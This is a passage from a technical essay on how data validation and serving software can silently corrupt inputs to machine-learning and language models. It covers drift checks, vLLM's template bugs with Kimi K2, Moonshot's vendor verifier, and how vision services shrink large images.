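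The right threshold also depends on the size of the batch. Suppose half of all users are in the United States and nothing is wrong. In a random batch of 1,000 requests, chance alone moves the American share by more than 0.01 about half the time. In a batch of a million, a movement that large is practically impossible. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore cause many false alarms at a small service, though it could work well for Google Play, which handled thousands of queries a second.

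### Tests for a dataset and tests for a shift

Amazon's Deequ, introduced by Schelter and colleagues in 2018, is modeled on the tests that programmers write for code. A user might declare that no order number appears twice or that the country column has no missing values, and Deequ checks whether the data complies. Fast Forward Labs' *Two approaches for data validation in ML production* (2019) contrasts Amazon's "unit-test approach" with Google's schema.

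Like TFDV, Deequ can propose its own rules. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes tools that profile a large dataset and suggest constraints, along with algorithms that set thresholds from past measurements. If the share of empty country fields had stayed between 1% and 2% for months, a jump to 30% would stand out, but a loss present from the start would not. The paper leaves generating tests for particular kinds of model to future work. This gap is important because the same loss can ruin a model that relies on the country and leave another unharmed.

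Statisticians would use a two-sample test for this problem, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of doing this in *Failing Loudly* (2019), mostly on images. A single pixel means little by itself, so they first reduced each picture to a few numbers. The best approach overall ran the old and new batches of pictures through an already trained classifier and compared its outputs, which requires no correct labels for the new pictures.

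Unlike a fixed threshold, a two-sample test adjusts for batch size, but with a great deal of data it flags differences too small to matter. If the American share moved from 50% to 50.2% between two batches of a million rows each, a standard test would give a probability of about 0.5% that a difference this large would arise by chance. An engineer would rarely want an alert for that change. The L-infinity distance is only 0.002, so a threshold of 0.01 would ignore it.

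When either method raises an alert, someone still has to find out whether the cause was a bug, a public holiday or a successful advertisement in Brazil.

### Images and free text

Schemas suit features with a known type and a limited range of values. A photo or a paragraph has neither, and TFDV's checks for them are much less thorough. One image rule measures the share of files in a format that TensorFlow supports. TFDV does not collect the statistics for this rule by default, and the rule would still pass a photo that was sideways or had red and blue swapped, as long as the file was a valid JPEG. For text, a rule can require a certain token to occur a minimum number of times in each sequence, which could catch a missing end marker but not a missing paragraph.

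TFDV can also run after the wrapper has converted text or images into numbers, and TensorFlow's guide recommends this for unstructured data in particular. Checking before and after conversion helps to locate a fault. If the raw text looks normal but the converted text has suddenly become shorter, the fault is probably in the conversion.

A team could add its own simple columns, such as each document's character count or the share of its characters outside the model's vocabulary, and apply the ordinary checks to them. Cutting every long document at 2,000 characters would produce a large spike at that length.

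Language models also make outputs harder to monitor. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (2025), Murphy and Underwood, the latter a co-author of the outage study, argue that even response time gives no stable threshold, since summarising hundreds of pages takes longer than answering a short question, and some short questions also take a long time. Replaying a fixed set of questions can flag good answers as deviations. If the expected answer to "How many legs do humans have?" is "Two", a more careful answer that mentions amputations counts as a deviation. They conclude that checking whether answers are correct in real time is almost impossible. That gives teams a reason to check inputs, but the available input checks were designed for tabular data.

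### Errors that keep every column's distribution

Suppose a faulty join gives each user the country of another user in the same batch. Half of the rows still contain "United States" and 30% still contain "India", so the L-infinity distance is exactly zero. Every value has the right type and belongs to the domain, yet most users have the wrong country or the right one only by chance. This kind of error is realistic, since the outage study's examples include incorrect joins.

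Looking at two columns together can expose the error. Before it, most users in Brazil would have had their phones set to Portuguese, and afterwards the link between country and language would disappear. TFX can calculate statistics across features, such as correlations. But a model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs to check, and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

The checks can also miss faults that affect a small share of the data. A fault that corrupts 0.5% of rows moves no value's share by more than 0.005, which is below a threshold of 0.01. On a service with ten million requests a day, it would affect 50,000 of them. If all 50,000 came from one model of phone, the fault might corrupt every request from that model without being noticeable in the overall statistics. TFX can calculate statistics for *slices*, or chosen subsets of the data, which would reveal such a fault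 if someone had defined a slice for that phone.

TFDV's drift check can miss slow errors because it compares consecutive batches, for example yesterday's data with today's. If a failing source lost another 0.5% of all rows each day, no daily comparison would reach the 0.01 threshold, although the total loss after 60 days would be 30%. Comparing each day with the original training data would catch the error on the third day, but it would also flag genuine changes in the store's customers since training.

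A distribution check also does not work on a single request. If the United States has a share of 0.50 in the training data, one request from an American user forms a batch with a share of 1. The distance is 0.50, and the check would raise an alarm about a valid input. Rules about type, range and domain work on one row, so a wrapper could apply them before the model answers. Shares can be compared only after enough requests have come in, and by then the model has already answered them.

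### Alarms that teams learn to ignore

Strict thresholds catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. If a model has 1,000 features, each checked once a day with a 1% false alarm rate, the team gets about ten false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If three real faults occur that month and the checks catch them all, about one alert in a hundred reflects a real fault.

Baylor and colleagues found that Google's teams tended to switch off data checks that raised many false alerts or were hard to understand. Teams also grew tired of alerts about small changes from TFX's checks on newly trained models, and eventually ignored them. Loose thresholds seemed to be enough for these model checks, because most of the bugs the teams knew about had changed the measurements dramatically. But Baylor and colleagues point out that this evidence is weak because subtler bugs may have gone unnoticed.

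No product team asked for the model checks when they were new, and few turned them on after hearing what they did. Teams could easily see that the checks needed extra configuration and computing, and that a failed check could leave an old model in service. They became eager to use the checks only after a problem in live use that a check would have prevented. In response, Google planned a version that needs no configuration and is on by default.

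Researchers have since studied how to reduce false alarms. Shankar and Parameswaran had proposed a system to help engineers detect a fault, trace it through the pipeline and react to it, whereas a simple check only detects it. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then focused on *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct. In a case study at a large technology company, its method's precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The same improvement would raise a precision of 40% to 84%, which could restore a team's trust in its alerts, but it would raise the 1% in the example above to only about 2%.

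Much of the work remains manual. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports that engineers kept their pipelines running with manual rules and on-call rotations, in which they take turns responding to problems. The interviewers had expected most of the maintenance of deployed models to be automated. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners said they did not monitor their model's performance in production at all.

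A company that rents a language model over the internet usually has no access to the data that trained the model. It can compare this week's requests with last week's, but a fault present in its wrapper since the first day will affect both. Murphy and Underwood note that a provider can also replace a model or its hidden instructions between requests without changing the model's name. When answers get worse, the customer then cannot easily tell whether its own wrapper or the provider's is responsible.

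## Kimi K2 on vLLM and errors in building the prompt

When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and build its prompts with any software they like. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes its Kimi models this way and also sells access to them through its own service. Other providers can therefore compare their results with Moonshot's, which come from a company that knows how the models are meant to run.

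vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how, in late 2025, an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, and sent it the 4,000 requests in Moonshot's tool-calling test. A call counts as successful if software can read it and its arguments fit the tool's description. Moonshot's service made 1,286 successful calls and no faulty ones, while the same model on vLLM made 218 successful calls.

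### The missing end of the prompt

Most requests that should have led to a tool call ended in ordinary text. The model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering the user.

vLLM accepts either a list of messages, to which it applies the chat template itself, or a finished prompt. To isolate the fault, the engineer ran Kimi's template code outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to vLLM's lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared. The model and the serving software were the same as before, so the fault had to lie in how vLLM applied the template. Kimi's own code served as a reference pipeline here, except that the engineer fed its output to the model instead of only comparing it.

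The template function takes an argument called add_generation_prompt, which adds the markers that open the assistant's turn. Kimi's code did not list this argument by name but accepted it through \*\*kwargs, Python's catch-all for extra arguments. vLLM passed on only the arguments that a function listed by name, so it dropped this one without an error.

vLLM did this for security. Outsiders had been able to send a vLLM server their own templates and template arguments, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) explains that an attacker could use them to exhaust the server's processor or memory. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-61620*, the hole affected versions from 0.5.1 up to, but not including, 0.11.0. The engineer was using 0.11.0, the first version with the repair.

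Moonshot's Kimi team fixed the problem by naming the argument in the model's published configuration. The engineer also proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard template arguments through.

### An empty message and old tool-call IDs

The second fault affected conversations in which the assistant had earlier called a tool without writing any text, leaving the content of its message empty. vLLM converts content into a standard internal form, a list of parts. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it copied the list's Python code into the prompt. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both forms.

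The third fault involved tool call IDs. Kimi K2's IDs should consist of the word "functions", the tool's name and a number, as in functions.search:0. Some conversations in the test contained older IDs such as search:0, and the model copied that format, labelling a new call search:2. vLLM's parser, which extracts tool calls from the model's output, looked for the tool's name after the full stop. When an ID had no full stop, the parser hit an internal error and discarded the otherwise valid call.

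| Fault | What the model received | What it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped argument | A prompt that stops after the user's message | The same prompt, followed by a marker for the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and a marker after which the reply begins |
| Empty message | `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` between the assistant's opening markers and its tool call | Nothing between them |
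| Old ID | `search:0` | `functions.search:0` |

Only the first two faults are input corruption, because vLLM delivered the old IDs exactly as they arrived. Moonshot's service renames every old ID before the model receives it, and Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* advises other providers to do the same. A check for differences between source and delivered input would therefore have flagged Moonshot's working service and passed vLLM despite its fault.

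The output parser lost the call after the model had written it. The two kinds of fault were still connected. When the engineer fixed the first two prompt errors, badly formed IDs also became much rarer.

### Results after the fixes

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 4,000 | 3,997 | 3,997 |
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Tool calls successful | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

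The last column comes from the post's table of results, which agrees with Moonshot's published results for vLLM. The post's text gives 971 successful calls and 316 failed ones, a total of 1,287 attempts instead of 1,325, so it may describe a different run. Successful calls rose 4.6-fold in the table and about 4.5-fold in the text.

Some of that gain may have come from a change in the test. At some point, Moonshot added the "functions" prefix to all the old IDs in its test requests, and vLLM does not report whether the second run used the corrected requests.

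Moonshot measures separately whether a provider calls tools at the right time and whether the calls are valid. For timing it compares each response with its own service's response to the same request:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the provider's calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider matched. After the fixes, vLLM had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. When Moonshot ran its own service several times, the average F1 was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. The repaired vLLM therefore matched Moonshot's service about as well as repeated runs of that service matched each other. The first vLLM run made only 248 calls, so its F1 could not have exceeded 33% even if every call had matched one of Moonshot's.

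Validity was still only 76%, compared with 100% on Moonshot's service. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request did not offer, such as an image generator that appeared only in the earlier conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that fit the available tools. vLLM had no such component at the time. A model can call a tool that isn't offered even when its prompt is correct, so this was neither an input fault nor a parsing fault. By July 2026, vLLM did constrain tool calls for a newer model, Kimi K3 (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026).

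Monitoring only for malformed tool calls can miss a problem. In Moonshot's results from November 2025, all 1,042 tool calls from the provider Groq were valid, but its F1 was 69.52%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. The cause can't be determined from these scores. It could be Groq's prompts, its copy of the model or something else.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built the tool-calling test because Kimi K2's performance varied across providers and customers had no easy way to check it, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). In 2026 the company released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside the model Kimi K2.6.

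Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users had seen odd benchmark scores, many of them caused by wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens. Moonshot began to enforce the right settings in its own interface, but further testing found widespread differences between its service and those of other companies. Users could not tell whether the model or the provider had caused a poor result.

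| Test | What it involves | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests that check the settings | A provider that does not enforce the required decoding settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in image preprocessing |
| AIME2025 | Competition mathematics with long answers | Errors in the cache of earlier calculations, or damage from storing the model at lower precision |
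| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-calling test | Calls at the wrong time or with invalid arguments |
| SWE-Bench | Programming tasks for an agent | Faults that appear only over a whole task |

OCRBench takes five minutes, but all the tests together took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot has not published its SWE-Bench test, which needs an isolated environment for running code.

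A low score narrows the search but doesn't identify the cause, because the tests check only what the service returns. EvalScope, an evaluation framework that includes the tool-calling test, scores a service by how often it calls tools when Moonshot did and how often the calls are valid. Moonshot's own service scores 91.0 on OCRBench. If another provider scored 80, its wrapper might be shrinking the images or swapping their colours, or the provider might be running a less precise copy of the model. A good score on AIME2025 would make a less precise copy less likely. Wrong settings should already have shown up in the first test, which a provider has to pass before the others begin. Narrowing the cause further requires capturing the prompt or rebuilding it, as the vLLM engineer did.

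The tool-calling test can also miss small faults. Results from Moonshot's service vary somewhat from run to run, so a fault that lowered F1 from 84% to 81% would still be acceptable. The test software, EvalScope, is also a wrapper. It repairs malformed arguments in a few of the old messages as it loads them, so the service under test never receives the malformed versions.

### Comparing prompts exactly

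Comparing prompts rather than answers avoids the problem of randomness in the answers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, makes this comparison unusually easy. It replaces the ordinary template with a Python program that turns a conversation directly into tokens. The part that lays out the conversation runs without the model or a graphics processor, so a developer can give the same conversation to this program and to a template and check whether the results are identical.

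Within hours of the release, Unsloth, which publishes converted versions of models, uploaded its own template for software that could not use Moonshot's program. The developer of ChatLint, a testing tool for chat templates, compared the two and posted the results on Unsloth's model page. They matched byte for byte on 419 of 824 conversations without tools and on none of the 1,176 conversations with tools.

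Every conversation with tools differed at least in the order and spacing of the tool descriptions, which Unsloth's template file described as cosmetic. The comparison did not measure whether this made the model's answers worse, but mismatched tool results clearly could. Suppose an agent requests the weather in Zurich and then the time, and the time arrives first. Moonshot's program puts the results back in the order of the calls. Unsloth's template put the labels in that order but left the contents in order of arrival, so the model received "14:00" as the weather, although both results were present and nothing looked malformed. Tools that run at the same time often finish out of order, so this would not be rare. vLLM's own code for Kimi K3 matches results to calls by their IDs, and leaves a group in its original order if it cannot match every result in it.

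The ChatLint developer offered a replacement template on Moonshot AI's model page. Its output matched that of Moonshot's program on all 24,000 randomly generated conversations. When another developer tried the template in llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, it failed whenever a tool result followed a tool call, because a variable in the template had the same name as a built-in function of llama.cpp's template engine. This fault at least produced an error message, and renaming the variable fixed it.

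An exact copy also reproduces any fault in the original. While writing the replacement, the ChatLint developer noticed that Moonshot's program silently skips messages from any role it does not recognise. One such role is "developer", which OpenAI now prefers for a developer's instructions in its interface.

Comparing prompts as text can miss errors, because identical text can produce different tokens. Another test on Moonshot AI's page examined a proposed replacement for Kimi K3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The two tokenizers produced the same tokens for all 1,016 test strings, but the replacement ignored an option that treats control markers typed by a user as ordinary text. Given a short phrase with the end-of-message marker written out in the middle, the original tokenizer produced eight ordinary tokens. The replacement produced four, including the real control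 token, so the model would have read the message as ending halfway through.

Another report on Moonshot AI's page found that two functions in the original tokenizer handled certain markers left over from Kimi K2 differently. One treated them as ordinary text, while the other gave them token IDs beyond the end of the model's vocabulary. Moonshot's program for building chat prompts avoids the problem, but software that calls the second function directly could crash.

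The vLLM engineer likewise recommends checking the final token IDs to find the subtlest faults, although the Kimi K2 errors were all visible in the text.

### A default instruction that disappears

A model's published template can also cause errors. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found such a case in a small model built for agents. When a request includes tools, the model's template adds a default instruction, in Chinese, on how to use them. If a developer supplies any system message (general instructions placed before the conversation), the template replaces the default with that message. With even a short system message, such as "You are an assistant with MCP tools", the model produced malformed text when generating several tool calls.

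Pasting the default instruction into the system message did not help, because the template adds two line breaks after a developer's message and none after its own default. Those two characters broke the output. Halloran infers that the model's training in tool use included only the version without the line breaks. The solution was to let the template insert its default and then add the developer's text after it.

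Halloran does not report how often calls broke before and after this change, so the size of the effect is unclear. The template was only part of the problem, because the repaired model was still poor at making several calls at once. It solved only one of 30 tasks that required two or more calls to the same function, and nearly always made a single call where two were needed.

The same model also had a loading fault that comparing tokens would not catch. The software set the values that encode each token's position to zero, so the model received the right tokens but no information about their order. The model wrote fluent but incoherent text, and no error appeared.

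### How often serving software damages its input

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied 929 bugs in five programs that run language models, including vLLM and llama.cpp. They randomly sampled bug reports each project had resolved by December 2024, removed unsuitable ones, and sorted the rest by symptom and cause. They found 28 causes in five groups.

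| Group of causes | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality, such as faulty algorithms | 432 | 41% |
| Environment, such as incompatible hardware or software versions | 301 | 29% |
| Configuration | 242 | 23% |
| Input and output processing | 41 | 4% |
| Memory and other resources | 37 | 4% |

The 41 input and output cases include 12 errors in splitting text into tokens, ten in reading requests, nine in handling images and other media, and two in character encoding. These 33 input cases make up about 3% of the total. The other eight affected the output.

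This probably underestimates how often such software damages a prompt. The study left out problems that began outside the serving program, and faults like those with Kimi K2 arise between the program and the model's own template. Liu and colleagues might have excluded such faults, or counted them under configuration, which includes 65 cases of incompatible models. Like Google's outage record, the study covers only faults that somebody noticed. About 65% of all the bugs caused a crash, which is hard to miss, but only 16 of the 41 input and output bugs did. Only 12 bugs in the whole sample were silent errors.

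### Whether the model reported a malformed prompt

vLLM's account does not mention a single reply in which Kimi K2 said that its prompt looked incomplete or garbled. The serving software gave no sign either. It completed 3,997 of the 4,000 requests both before and after the fixes, so a monitor that counted completed requests would have shown 99.925% each time.

Kimi K2's silence about the errors in its prompt is weak evidence that it could not detect them. The test recorded how each response ended and whether its tool calls were valid. If Kimi K2 had replied that a stray piece of Python code had appeared in the conversation, the test would have counted that as an ordinary reply without a tool call. The engineer read some of the raw output, but was looking for the cause of the failed calls and did not ask the model whether anything seemed wrong.

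The model also had different chances to notice the three faults. It could have remarked on the stray list, which was visible in the prompt. The old IDs looked like a convention, so the model followed them. When the argument was dropped, the prompt ended before the assistant's turn began, so the model did not yet have a turn in which to object.

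## Vision services that shrink large images

Unlike the faults in Kimi K2's prompts, the shrinking of large images mostly follows published rules, so a developer can often calculate in advance how many pixels of a small detail will reach the model. The developer still needs an experiment to find out whether the model can recognise the detail.

### Size rules of three services

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, give the example of a drone photo of a car park, 8000 by 6000 pixels, in which one car is 20 pixels wide. A user wants to know the car's colour. Newer Claude models accept at most 4,784 patches per image, so Anthropic's service shrinks the photo to 2212 by 1659 pixels, which fill 79 × 60 = 4,740 patches. The car shrinks in proportion:

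20 × 2212 / 8000 ≈ 5.5 pixels

That is about a fifth of the width of one patch. The delivered photo has less than 8% of the original's pixels.

Gemini's limits are in tokens instead of pixels. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models turn a picture into at most 280, 560, 1,120 (the default) or 2,240 tokens, depending on a setting. Google does not say how many pixels a token covers. Vohra and Xu estimated the size of the image delivered to Gemini 3.8 Flash from the smallest text the model could read, but they warn that their estimate may be too high.

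OpenAI measures image size in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Its GPT-6 Astra model receives photos at full size by default, but the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. The drone photo needs 250 × 188 = 47,000 patches, so the service would reject it.

| Model, at its default setting | Limit on one image | Drone photo on arrival | Width of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 patches | 2212 × 1659 | 5.5 pixels |
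| Other Claude models | 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches | 1270 × 952 | 3.2 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,120 tokens | About 2,600 pixels wide | About 6.5 pixels |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,048 pixels and 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 4.6 pixels |
| GPT-5.5 | 6,000 pixels and 10,000 patches | About 3670 × 2750 | 9.2 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30,000 patches | Rejected | – |

A developer who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-6 Astra without changing any settings would first send the model a car 5 pixels wide and then one 9 pixels wide, with no warning either time, and would then get an error.

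Services also report how many tokens each request used. In Vohra and Xu's tests, these counts matched those calculated from the size rules. On Claude, a developer can therefore detect shrinking by comparing the reported count with the count expected for the original size. This does not work on Gemini, because at the default setting a photo with the drone photo's proportions becomes 38 × 28 = 1,064 tokens whether it is small or large.

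### An eye exam for vision models

Vohra and Xu tested seven models to measure how small a detail can be before a model loses it. Each image showed a random five-character code on a small white label against a plain grey background. A thick red ring marked the label, so the model had to read the code but not search for it. The capital letters came in ten sizes, from 4 to 128 pixels tall, and the background came in four. Each combination of sizes had 20 codes, so most models saw 800 images at each setting. A reading counted only if all five characters were right. Each position had 22 possible characters, so a random guess had about a one in five million chance of being correct.

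The table shows the *readable size*, the letter height in original pixels at which a model read half of the codes.

| Model | Image 1,024 pixels wide | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
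| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

OpenAI's "high" setting shrinks large images to 2,500 patches instead of rejecting them. With this setting, Sol could read the largest images, but only where the letters were about 16 pixels tall.

To check whether shrinking caused the rise, Vohra and Xu also sent Claude the images at the size limits of its older models. On the two largest backgrounds, the newer limits keep 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so if shrinking were the only cause, the readable size should be 1.74 times as large at the older limits. On the largest images it was 1.73 times as large for Haiku and 1.78 times for Sonnet, but on images 4,096 pixels wide it was only about 1.55 times as large for both. Shrinking therefore explains much of what Claude lost, but not all of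 it.

Shrinking explains less for Qwen, an open model. The service that hosts Qwen left the three smaller backgrounds at full size, yet the readable size still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) found related effects in ten open models after enlarging pictures, or placing them unchanged on a bigger white background, and asking the same questions again. Llama-3.2-11B answered about half of the questions wrongly at first, but it answered only 11.4% of all questions wrongly in every version of the picture. Some of the later successes were probably luck, since the model had many attempts. Schild and de Melo also point to shifts in patch boundaries and to attention spreading over more tokens. Padding that made a picture unusually long did more harm than padding in both directions, although it added fewer tokens. A wrong answer about a large image therefore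 doesn't prove that the service removed the detail.

### Tiles and zooming

Vohra and Xu next asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in real photos, such as street scenes, satellite images and security footage. They sent each photo whole and in two other forms. In the tiled version, the model received an overview of the photo and four or nine overlapping pieces cut from the original. In a *two-step zoom*, the model first named the region it needed, then received that region, cut from the original, along with the overview.

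| Model | Whole photo | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles. Gemini's highest resolution setting helped much less than either method, adding 5.5 points for Flash-Lite and 3.7 for Flash. The OpenAI models scored low on whole photos mostly because OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the photos, and rejections counted as wrong answers. Sol correctly answered 79.0% of the questions about the other photos.

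The gain from tiles is larger than the harm from shrinking, because tiles also helped when the photo had not been shrunk. On the 304 questions where Claude received the whole photo at full size, tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the photos that the service had shrunk, tiles added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. Most of the benefit for Haiku therefore has a cause other than shrinking.

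Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, offer an explanation based on about 187,000 requests to 12 models. They argue that a model misses an object either because the object covers too few tokens or because a single request gives the model too much to search and report. They calculate the number of tokens an object spans on each side as

S = m × s / t

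where m is the object's size in original pixels, s is the scale of the delivered image and t is the width of a token in pixels. For the car on Claude, S = 20 × 0.2765 / 28 ≈ 0.2. To test the second cause on its own, they packed eight tiles of a drawing into one request without changing their scale. GPT-5.6 then found 47% of the symbols it was looking for, compared with 77% when each tile had its own request. Tiles can help with both problems, which fits the gains on photos that Claude received at full size.

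Shi and colleagues recommend that an object m pixels wide span at least S = 1.5 tokens. At that scale, an image of width W and height H takes at least (W × H / m²) × S² tokens. The drone photo would take (48,000,000 / 400) × 2.25 = 270,000 tokens, compared with 4,740 for the shrunken version. A single crop around the car takes far fewer tokens, but someone has to know where the car is. The recommendation is cautious for newer models. On test images with the same number of tokens, Gemini 3.8 found 90% of objects when they were 0.76 tokens wide, and Gemini 4 found 90% when they were only 0.29 tokens wide.

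Tiling can also make results worse if it shrinks the objects in the image. Some software rescales every image to give objects a fixed size in pixels, then cuts it into tiles. On one small drawing, this shrank the symbols from 2.86 tokens to 1.40, and GPT-5.4 found 75% of them instead of 100%. Tiles that shrank the objects lowered the share found in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data. Shi and colleagues therefore advise never shrinking an image when splitting it, and overlapping neighbouring tiles by the width of one object so that no boundary cuts an object in two.

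The crops must also come from the original file, because enlarging the shrunken copy cannot restore the detail that resizing removed. If the wrapper discards the original after resizing, the agent cannot recover that detail by zooming in. Sending every image at full size can also reduce accuracy. In GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, F1 on 14 large drawings fell to 0.33, from 0.89 when the researchers first shrank the drawings to 1,600 pixels.

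Vohra and Xu had hoped an agent could decide when to zoom using only the size rules and the eye exam. Their check predicted whether a detail 16 pixels tall would stay readable, and zoomed if it would not. For Claude and Gemini, it sent at least 96% of the photos whole and scored 11 to 14 points below tiling. The objects that the benchmark marked had a median size of 36 pixels, yet tiling still helped. Reading half of the printed codes at some size is evidently much easier than answering a question about an object of that size in a crowded scene.

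### What models say when the detail is gone

When a photo is shrunk rather than lost, the model still receives an image, and most of the scene may be clear. Vohra and Xu tested what models say about the missing detail, using questions that a model answered correctly from tiles but not from the whole photo. Every question included the option of answering that the image did not show enough detail to tell. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

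| Model | Said it could not tell | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Claude and Gemini reported the problem about equally often, but Gemini stated all its guesses confidently. The true share of guesses is probably higher for both, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer and is left out of the comparison. Some questions may not involve lost detail, since each model answered between 8 and 37 questions correctly from the whole photo but incorrectly from tiles.

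Claude's unsure replies were a useful signal for when to send tiles. An agent that sent the whole photo first, and tiles only after an unsure reply, scored within 1.4 points of always using tiles and needed 62% to 70% as many image tokens. With Gemini, the same method scored 2.7 to 3.7 points below always using tiles.

Models behaved differently with printed codes. Vohra and Xu looked at codes less than half the readable size. No model read any of these codes correctly, and the models rarely claimed to have read them. Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence in 98% of these cases, but they were confident that the code was unreadable. Software that checked only the confidence score would have wrongly concluded that they had read the code.

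Vohra and Xu believe the format accounts for much of the difference. A model has to produce all five characters of a code, while a multiple-choice question always offers a plausible answer. Prior expectations may matter too, because a model can guess that a car is white since many cars are, but it can't infer any part of a random code from the rest of the image. Experiments in *Believing Is Seeing* support this explanation, since blurring an image made models more likely to answer from what they expected to see. The eye exam also made the loss obvious, with a red ring around an illegible smudge, whereas a small object can vanish from a photo without a trace. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, though offering the same codes as multiple-choice answers would be one way to start. None of them explains why Claude was less confident than Gemini, because both had the same photos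 and options.

Even an honest reply can mislead the user. A model may correctly report that the shrunken image it received does not show enough detail, when the original does. The user may then look for a better photo instead of sending a crop of the one they have.

### Misplaced clicks

Resizing can also make an agent that operates a computer click in the wrong place. The agent's software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with the coordinates to click. If the service has shrunk the screenshot, the coordinates refer to the smaller image and don't match the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions.

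Suppose a screen measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and an older Claude model receives the screenshot at 1456 by 819. A button at (1500, 900) on the screen is at about (1138, 683) in the delivered image. If the software clicks the screen at the image coordinates without converting them, it misses by 362 pixels horizontally and 217 vertically. The error is zero at the top left corner and grows with distance from it, so a test with a menu in that corner might not reveal it.

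The conversion also has to use the image's actual size after shrinking. In the example, the limit on patches reduces the longer side to 1,456 pixels, below the service's limit of 1,568 for that side. A developer who converts with 1,568 instead would place the click about 1,393 pixels from the left, still 107 pixels short. Anthropic also warns about the blank pixels its service adds at the right and bottom to make each side a multiple of 28. Including them in the calculation shifts every point slightly.

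Converting coordinates corrects the position of a click but does not restore lost detail. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 screen is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot, so clicks tend to land close to it but miss. Anthropic recommends letting the model zoom in before it clicks, or making the buttons larger. It reports that neither splitting screenshots into tiles nor changing the resizing method improved click accuracy, although the resizing method had mattered for small image classifiers. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

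It is safer to have ordinary software convert positions in a crop into positions on the full image. Shi and colleagues tested agents that chose their own crops and had to report positions on the full drawing. With Gemini 3.8, 64% of the agent's points were close enough to a symbol, compared with 95% when the model was given tiles and the researchers' program converted the positions. With Qwen3-VL, the figures were 21% and 70%. Both agents counted the symbols as accurately as the same models did with tiles.

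### An error in place of a resized image

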